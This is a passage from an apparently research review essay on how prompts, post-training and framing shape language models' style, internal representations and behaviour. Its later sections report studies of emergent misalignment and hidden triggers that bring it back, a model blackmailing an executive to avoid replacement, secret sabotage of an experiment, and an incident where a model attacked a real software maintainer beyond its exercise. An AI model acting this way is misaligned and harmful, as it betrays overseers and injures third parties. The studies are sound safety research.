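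All the models did much worse in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score close to 40 (higher is worse), which even the worst English results barely exceeded. The Czech version has more samples and eight dimensions instead of six, which would make its scores about a third higher even if the models did equally well in both languages, but the actual gap is much larger. Czech continuations were typically more cohesive and more factual in tone than the originals, and they addressed the reader less. No base model could write usable Czech, so the Czech results can't be used to measure the effect of post-training.

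### Base and post-trained models

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score in English, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two parts of the human texts. The much older davinci-002 also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most models failed. The post-trained version of Llama produced almost the same involvement and persuasion scores across a group of texts, as though the style of the prompt no longer affected them.

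Reinhart and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3. Its base versions used most features at close to human rates, while its post-trained versions deviated much more from those rates. The 70-billion-parameter models differed little from the 8-billion-parameter ones in how they used these features.

Base models do not write exactly like people. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human text from the output of one model. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature was right only about 75% of the time for base Llama, but well over 90% for the post-trained models. A classifier that also considers combinations of features did much better on the base models. Base models seem to get individual features roughly right but combine them in ways that people do not.

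Both studies have the same weakness, because only post-trained models need an instruction to continue a text. The instruction is itself a framing. A user's request for 5,000 words in a matching style may call for a different kind of writing than the text alone would. The gap between base and post-trained models therefore combines the effects of training, the instruction and the chat format.

### The effect of a long system prompt

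For the benchmark, Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo once with their short instruction and once with a leaked copy of the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. The long prompt shifted the model's style by a large and similar amount in every type of text, bringing it closer to the style of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the short instruction. With the long prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked near the bottom for similarity to human style in English, but in the top quarter in Czech.

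The model and the human texts were the same both times, so the prompt caused the change. It is less clear which part of the prompt was responsible, because the position of the instruction also changed. The short instruction came before each sample, but ChatGPT's system prompt contains no request to continue a text, so the researchers added one after the sample. The long prompt also led the model to refuse 7% of the English samples, compared with 1.6% or less in every other condition. The result comes from a single 2023 model, but it shows that the instruction could account for part of the apparent effect of post-training.

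### Asking for a register without a sample

Continuing a text is easier than writing in a register from scratch, because the sample already contains the patterns to copy. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) therefore gave seven open post-trained models only a description of the situation. The prompt described the speakers and topics for a conversation, and supplied a summary for a BBC news story. The other three registers were academic introductions, how-to articles and short stories from an online forum.

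The study compared 600 texts by each model with 600 human texts in each register, using all 67 of Biber's linguistic features. Its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only when two collections have the same distribution of features, so it detects differences in how much the texts vary as well as differences in their averages. In every register, every model's texts were further from the human texts than two sets of human texts were from each other. The models had particular difficulty with spoken conversation, which all seven made too informational. As in the continuation studies, the models generally overused participial clauses and nominalizations. The main exception was the Qwen family, which did not overuse them in stories.

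Qwen models came closest to human conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest to human academic and how-to writing. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually brought models only slightly closer to human writing, though it brought the smallest Llama model much closer in news and stories. Varying the order, tone and formality of the conversation prompt changed how far the models were from human conversation but not their ranking. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) similarly found that prompting only marginally changed how ChatGPT varied its style across registers.

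### News writing by two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) examined one genre, the opening paragraph of a *New York Times* article. It compared base models from 2023 with newer post-trained ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, giving each model a headline and the first three words of the paragraph. The researchers used a detailed computer grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence, then measured their variety with the Shannon index, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each construction. Two equally common constructions give an index of 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33.

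Human journalists used the widest range of constructions in both 2023 and 2025, and the newer models used the narrowest. The grammar also sorts words into detailed types, such as verbs that take a particular kind of object. The 2023 models used a more varied mix of these types than the journalists did, and the newer models used a much less varied mix than the 2023 models. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer. The share was slightly higher for the 2023 models, but only 1% to 4% for the newer ones.

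Post-training is only one possible cause. The newer models also differed in size and training data, and they were prompted to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of two or three sentences. Fitting a news story into two or three sentences probably makes those sentences long.

### Loss of range after post-training

The best evidence that training itself narrows style comes from following a single model through post-training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took 3,353 stories from *The New Yorker*, a series of writing workshops and a self-publishing site, and gave the openings to OLMo 32B at four stages of training. The base model received the bare opening. The three later versions all received the same instruction, so the differences among them come from training alone. For *The New Yorker*, the results were as follows, with style measured by a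 neural network instead of by grammatical counts:

| Writer | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After preference training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After rewards for checkable answers | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With the same instruction, preference training cut the variation from 0.84 to 0.49 and moved the style further from human writing, so the instruction cannot explain the whole loss of variation. The finding that base models write more like people also needs qualifying. The base model's stories in the table were closest to human style as a collection, but they varied six times as much as the human stories. Averages like those in the English and Czech benchmark would not show most of this extra variation.

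After the last stage of training, the genre of the opening had almost no effect on the style of the model's text. The largest gap between the model's versions was 0.01, compared with 0.61 between the three human collections on the same measure of distance. The opening of a *New Yorker* story and the opening of an amateur one led to almost the same style, even though each contained at least 40% of the story. This fits the idea that post-training selects one persona, but it also fits simpler explanations that Li and colleagues consider, such as the people who rate responses preferring conventional prose.

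Other studies agree that post-training reduces variety but disagree about which stages do so. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a drop at every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 answers to each prompt from versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Instruction tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the version trained to reason step by step and 38% in the version trained to answer directly. Preference training removed a further 4% in the first and 23% in the second. Reward training then restored 4% in the first and removed 5% in the second. Versions that went straight from the base model to reward training kept about 93% of the variety. The training data therefore seems to matter as much as the method.

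The studies disagree more sharply about vocabulary. Gude and colleagues found that it narrowed, while Karouzos and colleagues found that it held steady or widened even as meanings converged. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues measured a rise in lexical variety from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both results can be right, because Gude and colleagues counted grammatical types of word across thousands of news paragraphs, and Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct word sequences among answers to a single prompt. A model can phrase one answer in 16 ways and still use the same few kinds of word everywhere. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares several earlier studies and finds that they, too, use "diversity" to mean different things.

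Less varied writing isn't necessarily worse. An AI judge preferred the post-trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But generated stories can be extremely similar. In a 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno, described in Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, nearly 90% of 20,000 stories from four recent models contained a name like Elias or Elara, a setting like a lighthouse, or a job like clockmaker.

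More training can restore some of the range. The same bibliography describes a 2025 experiment by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which training models on tweets made their tweets much more like human ones. Prompting may be less reliable, at least for opinions. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that models trained to favour one side of a cultural disagreement became worse at taking the other side when told to.

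### Facts and judgements in the text

These studies measure how faithfully a model carries on a style, not whether the style changes what the model treats as true or likely. "The committee approved the bill on Tuesday" and "The committee rejected the bill on Tuesday" have the same grammar and average word length, so Biber's method gives them identical scores. In the English and Czech benchmark, the instruction to post-trained models also said that the text did "not need to be factually correct". How well the style matches human writing is therefore no evidence of whether the content is accurate.

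Some changes in style come with changes in content. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models left out names, dates and measurements that journalists would include, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. They suspect that developers trained the models to avoid false statements, which is easier when a text makes fewer specific claims. They did not check whether the remaining claims were true.

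Li and colleagues found that in *The New Yorker* stories, about 20% of human sentences expressed conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the fully trained model's. If the same tendencies carry over to stories about the future, a base model would write too many crises and a post-trained model too few, regardless of what either had learned about the events.

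## Evidence from training and from inside the network

Different mechanisms could produce the same grammatical counts in a model's text, so some researchers experiment on the model itself. Some label training documents with their source, or keep the training answers fixed and change the requests before them, then test what the model has learned. Others record the network's internal activity while it processes a prompt. Both kinds of experiment suggest that models tie what they learn to the context where they learned it, sometimes through cues that a human reader would ignore.

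### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of encyclopedia articles, books, product reviews, news and forum posts. They labeled each passage with a control code at the start, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". In the mixture formula, the code fixes the source z, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the text.

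The same opening led to different documents depending on the code. After "A knife", the Horror code produced a passage with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. "My neighbor is" became a complaint about a jerk under Relationships and text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal.

Web addresses also worked as codes, and changing the year in an address changed the people in the story. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. For 2007 the model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair, for 2014 about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. The 2007 pairing was not fully accurate, because the address was dated 20 September, almost three months after Blair left office.

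The model can also work backwards, using Bayes' rule to rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence. Its top source for "Global warming is a lie" was a Reddit forum for simple explanations. With a full stop added, the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories. Punctuation can be a clue to where a text comes from, but few readers would draw that conclusion from a full stop. These hand-picked examples show that a code can change the text, but not how often it does.

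### Training with web addresses

Developers usually discard a document's web address before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) instead put a line with the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. They left this line out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Throughout training, the model had to predict only the document's text, not the website's name.

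A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without addresses averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens, and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. A model that skipped the final stage and saw addresses throughout its training averaged only 50.3% when the questions came without an address.

Gao and colleagues then put web addresses in the prompt. One belonged to 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts, and another to Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the model trained with addresses when the prompt contained no solved examples.

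| Address in the prompt | Easier school science | Harder school science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Neither address contains anything that helps answer the questions, yet the two common-sense scores differ by 7.3 points. With about 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap, though it could explain some of the smaller ones. The model had the same knowledge in every row but used less of it than it could have when there was no address.

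Adding a web address to the prompt improved scores much less when the prompt also contained five solved examples. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as a quiz site's, and the average score rose only from 56.7% to 57.2%. The examples had probably already made clear what kind of text should follow, which fits the prediction that each added cue has less effect. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different addresses.

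The researchers sampled 4,096 passages from each model, using either no prompt or only Wikipedia's address, and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. Wikipedia's address lowered the toxicity of both models, but it had more effect on the model trained with addresses. With the address, that model's passages were several times less toxic than those the ordinary model wrote without a prompt. The ordinary model had never seen addresses used as labels, so it presumably learned the association from addresses that appear within web pages. Addresses barely changed its test scores, which rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. The large differences in the table therefore come from models trained to use addresses, and most chatbots were not trained that way.

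Another test replaced every address in the training data with a random string. The model's average stayed at 56.7%, so the training benefit comes from knowing which documents belong together, regardless of the label's wording. Steering with an invented address, however, can only work if the model has learned what words like "fact" and "quiz" tend to mean in an address.

### When labels help and when they hurt

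Results on the gain in training are mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce it with the recipe from Gao and colleagues, perhaps because they used different text and a different testing program. Their own recipe, which mixed documents with and without URL labels throughout training, needed 60 billion tokens to match the score that ordinary training reached with 100 billion. But this advantage appeared only when the prompt included five solved examples, with a score of 47.8% against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Labels for topic, format and quality did not speed up training, though topic and format labels could still steer the text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help if they are fine-grained enough.

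An experiment with artificial languages suggests why prompt length matters. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) used 32 grammars, built from five choices that were each between two sets of rules, and generated training text from all of them. Some models were trained on the text alone. For others, half of the sequences began with labels that revealed three or all five of the choices. Every model then had to complete a sequence grammatically from an unlabelled opening.

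| Symbols in the opening | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

Given five symbols, the models trained with labels almost always failed. Classifiers using their internal activity identified the grammar no better than chance, while the model trained without labels did much better. Models that could rely on a label had apparently not learned to infer the source from a few symbols. Ordinary language models get no labels and have to infer the source from the text alone, which would make them responsive to small cues in a short prompt.

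A label's influence can also go beyond what the probabilities justify. Fan and colleagues ran their model with and without a label and combined the raw scores for each token:

score = s₀ + γ × (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the score without the label and s₁ the score with it. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and they used 1.5 to exaggerate the label's effect. Suppose two words are equally likely without a label, and ordinary conditioning on the label makes one four times as likely as the other. That word's probability rises from 50% to 80% with γ at 1, and to 89%, or odds of eight to one, with γ at 1.5. The bigger shift may give a more typical horror story, but as Fan and colleagues point out, the result is no longer a faithful probability distribution. A forecast read from it would be overconfident because the label's effect has been deliberately exaggerated.

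### The same answers after different requests

In a conversation, the user's request partly serves as a label for the assistant's answer, because it suggests why the assistant gave it. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations, depends on what the request suggests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Betley and others, which used three sets of training data. In the first, users asked for help with ordinary programming tasks and the assistant wrote insecure code without warning them. The model trained on this set praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. In the second, the assistant's answers were identical, but users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. In the third, the assistant answered the ordinary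 requests with secure code. Neither the second nor the third set produced broad misalignment.

Since the first two sets contain the same code, the difference must come from the requests. An assistant that gives insecure code to someone who needs a working program looks malicious, while one that gives it to a teacher as an example looks helpful. Betley and colleagues proposed this explanation, and it fits the persona selection model, in which training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character.

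Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the effect into a training technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add to the training data a system prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove the prompt after training. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to other topics. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

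The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the misalignment that training on insecure code would otherwise cause, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The prompt also worked for two other training sets, one of reward hacking, in which an assistant games a test instead of doing the task, and one of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The unpopular tastes are harmless, so it is surprising that training on them causes misalignment and that a prompt about malice prevents it.

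The content of the added sentence matters. A prompt about an assistant whose code often contains subtle errors prevented the misalignment, but a similar prompt about an assistant that writes code, with no mention of errors, did not.

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising. Training changes a network most when the network gives the training answer a low probability. For a single token with probability p, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a model would begin an answer in Spanish 2% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to speak Spanish. The push towards Spanish is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. With the instruction, training therefore teaches the model little about answering in Spanish but still teaches it to use capitals.

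To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the system prompt. "You are Bob" held back the learning of Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although only the earlier training linked Bob to Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well, which the explanation does not account for. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites further support from Wichers and colleagues, who found that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly also inoculate against it better. Its own inoculation prompts often failed to produce misalignment in a model before training, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" was more effective.

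### When the old framing returns

If training ties a behaviour to a framing, the behaviour should return when a prompt uses that framing. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on requests for teaching material. On standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers. When they added that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. A model trained on secure code still gave almost none with the same wording. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

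A topic or a format can also be the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned replies to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. When GPT-4o was instead trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. This rose to 25% when it was given a system prompt to answer in the form of a Python string, a harmless format that resembles the training data.

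Inoculated models have the same weakness. The prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought back misalignment in GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code with the malicious prompt, though it had no such effect on models without that training. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset of harmless personal answers that match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Models trained on it called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the dataset's answer format. The researchers then inoculated new models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but they did so nearly every time when it was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour at a substantial rate, although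 the results varied widely between training runs.

An instruction and its opposite share most of their words, so these triggers seem to depend more on resemblance than on meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly used an invented word as the inoculation and found that a prompt negating it often still produced misaligned behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also replace the English instruction with a new token, which they remove before release so that users cannot easily bring the harmful behaviour back. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The method worked for reward hacking but failed for harassment and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

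The resemblance between prompts may be better measured inside the network than by their wording. A network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer updates. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared prompts by the hidden states they produce just before the model answers. They trained two Qwen models on bad medical, legal, financial and other advice, with the malicious system prompt as inoculation. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% with the malicious prompt. Because that prompt is an open instruction to be malicious, the researchers also tried many others, including harmless ones.

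Prompts tended to bring back more misalignment when their hidden states were closer to the average hidden state from training. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in one with 14 billion parameters. For a standard measure of how similar the prompts are in meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. The difference was larger when Kwon and colleagues inoculated against capital letters. Hidden states then gave correlations of about 0.9, while similarity in meaning gave slightly negative ones. So two prompts that look unrelated to a reader can put a model in nearly the same state. These are correlations, and the experiment did not test whether altering the hidden states would change the behaviour.

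Two 2025 studies cited by Kwon and colleagues gave reasons to look inside the network. Wang and colleagues studied features that correspond to personas, and Chen and colleagues studied directions for character traits. In this work, researchers could detect a trait such as malice in the network's internal activity, and strengthen or weaken it by changing that activity.

### How an instruction changes internal activity

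Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked how complicated a prompt's effect on the hidden state is. They gave models the same short stories under two instructions, for example "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and looked for one rule that would turn every story's hidden state under the first instruction into its hidden state under the second. They tested three language models and three models that also take images.

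They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

- a shift, which adds the same list of numbers to every hidden state
- a shift with a rotation or reflection, and the same stretch in all directions
- the same, but with a different amount of stretch along each axis
- an affine map, which can also mix the axes together
- a nonlinear map, in the form of a small neural network

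The plain shift accounted for the largest share of the change, measured on stories not used to fit the rule. But a shift leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so it cannot reproduce the effect of an instruction to name the emotion, which brings joyful stories closer to one another and moves them further from sad ones. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing this effect, and the nonlinear map added little.

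Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested whether the rules affect behaviour. They ran a model under the first instruction, used a rule to transform the hidden state at one layer, and let the model continue. This change alone often made the model respond to the second instruction, and the more flexible rules brought its answers closer to the ones it would give under that instruction. This is causal evidence that a fairly simple change inside the network can substitute for a change in the prompt. However, the experiment changed the task, and changing the genre or role while keeping the task the same may work differently.

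### Facts that flip during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) examines how a conversation affects a model's internal representation of what is true. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open post-trained model. They started with yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was the correct answer to half the questions and "No" to the other half. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its hidden state as it read the answer.

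Next they trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction along which true answers score high and false ones low. The margin for a question is the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, the margin is 5. A negative margin means the false answer looks more factual than the true one.

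The first trial used a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model answers two questions incorrectly. After this exchange, the margin for other facts turned negative. Perhaps the classifier had learned to recognize the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange. To succeed, it had to find a direction that marked the true answer in both cases.

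They then placed whole conversations in front of the questions. In one, from earlier published research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions hold to be centres of energy in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, and the researchers simply replayed them as though it had. In both cases the margin for general facts stayed positive, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation turned negative. The model's answers changed in the same way:

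| Questions | Correct with no earlier text | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers counted "no" as the correct answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), though the right answer is open to dispute. The chakras questions are less ambiguous, and on those the model went from mostly right to always wrong.

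A simple shift like the one Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured cannot explain this, because the margin is the difference between two scores, and adding the same amount to the hidden states of both answers leaves it unchanged. The conversation must have moved true and false answers relative to each other for chakras but not for sound in space.

Several variations help narrow down the cause. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user mentions an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin moved most of the way back but stayed negative. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small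 in the 4-billion-parameter one.

Stories had much less influence. The user asked for a science-fiction story, the model supplied one, and the questions followed. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed it somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more when the text gives them a role than when it is openly fiction. However, the stories also differed from the conversations in plot and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional label. The questions also came after the story had ended, when the model was an assistant again, so the result is weak evidence of what a character inside a story would say. A forecast written as fiction relies on what such a character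 says.

### Changed belief, played role or poor probe

The negative margin may not mean that the model has come to believe something new, even though its answers changed along with its internal activity. The conversation about chakras contained no evidence about them, and a script written by another model had about the same effect as Gemma's own words. In the scripted argument, the supposed belief reversed each time the speaker changed. The conversation also didn't alter the network's weights, so the same question in a new conversation would get the old answer.

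Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the model is playing a role. This would account for the swings in the argument, the weak effect of stories and the partial recovery when the model turns critic. It would also account for the general facts, since someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. Murray Shanahan, one of the paper's authors, helped develop the role-play theory, and the team claims only that the results are consistent with it. A direct test would track the character and the facts at the same time. In 2026, Lu and colleagues described an "assistant axis", a direction in internal activity that reflects how close a model is to its default Assistant persona. If the role explanation is right, a conversation that flips the margin should also move the model along that axis.

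The problem may also lie in the classifier. It learned from general facts in two settings, and its direction may not mean the same thing in a third. Lampinen and colleagues tried another method, which finds a direction without labels showing which answers are true. After long conversations, it often did worse than chance even on general facts. They also pushed the model's hidden states along a direction that normally makes it answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras, though on consciousness the effect stayed the same.

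The model could be playing a role while the probe is also a poor measure of truth. The probe's direction may track what the current speaker would assert, which matches the facts as long as the speaker is the usual Assistant. The opposite-day control rules out only the simplest version of this, in which the speaker openly says the reverse of the truth. A better control would train the classifier on many roles and test it on a new one. If some direction still marked the true answers, the model would be representing the facts while playing a believer. If none did, a linear classifier could not recover the facts in that conversation.

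The evidence suggests that framing leads a model to play a role rather than lastingly change its beliefs, but researchers don't yet know whether the true answer remains somewhere in the network. Until they do, reading a forecast from the model's internal activity is not a way to avoid the effects of framing, because that reading can change with the conversation, as the written answer does.

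## Scenarios described as tests or as real

Safety researchers mostly study models in invented situations, such as a fictional company whose AI agent could harm someone to achieve its goal. If a model behaves well only when it takes the situation to be a test, it could pass every test and still do harm in use. The evidence on the effect of calling a situation real seems to conflict. In a 2025 experiment, a model behaved far worse in runs where it said the situation was real. In a 2026 experiment, telling another model that its target was a real person made no difference.

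### Blackmail rates in a fictional company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose the affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

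These figures do not show that taking the situation for real caused the blackmail. Every run had the same prompt, and the model's own words determined which group a run fell into. Whatever led it to write that the situation was real may also have led it to blackmail. Suppose that chance word choices early on make half the runs read like a thriller and half like a cautious memo, and that the statement about reality has no effect on what follows:

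| | Thriller-like runs | Cautious runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all runs | 50% | 50% |
| Model says the situation is real | 90% | 10% |
| Model blackmails, whatever it has said | 60% | 5% |

Among runs where the model writes that the scenario is real, the blackmail rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5%, or 54.5%. Among the other runs it is 10.5%. The difference is close to the published gap, even though the statement has no effect on blackmail in this example. The true effect could still be large, because a statement becomes context for everything the model writes next. To measure it, researchers would have to assign the statement at random, so that the two groups of prompts differed only in the statement.

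A similar comparison, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), gave a slightly opposite result. The study placed models in a simulated AI laboratory, where they ran an experiment they had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs: 7 of the 12 in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and 4 of the 8 in which it did not. One more case of sabotage among those eight would have reversed the order, so the difference is very weak evidence about cause. Lynch and colleagues also warn that a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

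### The replay of the July 2026 incident

After a real incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an experiment that did change the prompt. The incident began in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and turned the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

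During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If that belief explained the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

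Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. In long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 statements suggesting or asserting that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Another AI model simulated the rest of the world, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real person.

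Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when given 16 factual statements about who would suffer, and fewer statements made no difference. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs.

The same facts did change the model's answers when the researchers stopped the task and asked it directly. About four statements were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With more statements, it gave that answer more consistently but attacked just as often. Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

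The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between words and actions. A direct question is itself a framing that may bring out the usual Assistant more than the task does. Lampinen and colleagues found evidence that a model's internal signal for truth shifts with its role, which fits this explanation.

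The unchanged attack rate is limited evidence about the statements' effect. The rate was already at or near 100% without them, so a change in how strongly the model leans towards attacking would be hard to detect. The summary also described an attack already under way. In the mixture formula, a long record of attacking is strong evidence about the character, and 16 new statements may not outweigh it. The same statements might have had more effect at the start of the task. The replay was also a simulation, and a model that noticed this would have been right to ignore claims that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not affect their main findings on Mythos 5, but they excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it so often suspected a simulation.

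### Reasons for calling a target simulated

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one too. Another was the circular argument that a proper exercise would never require attacking a real person, so this person could not be real. Mythos 5 sometimes treated the year 2026 on the system's clock as a sign that the scenario was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

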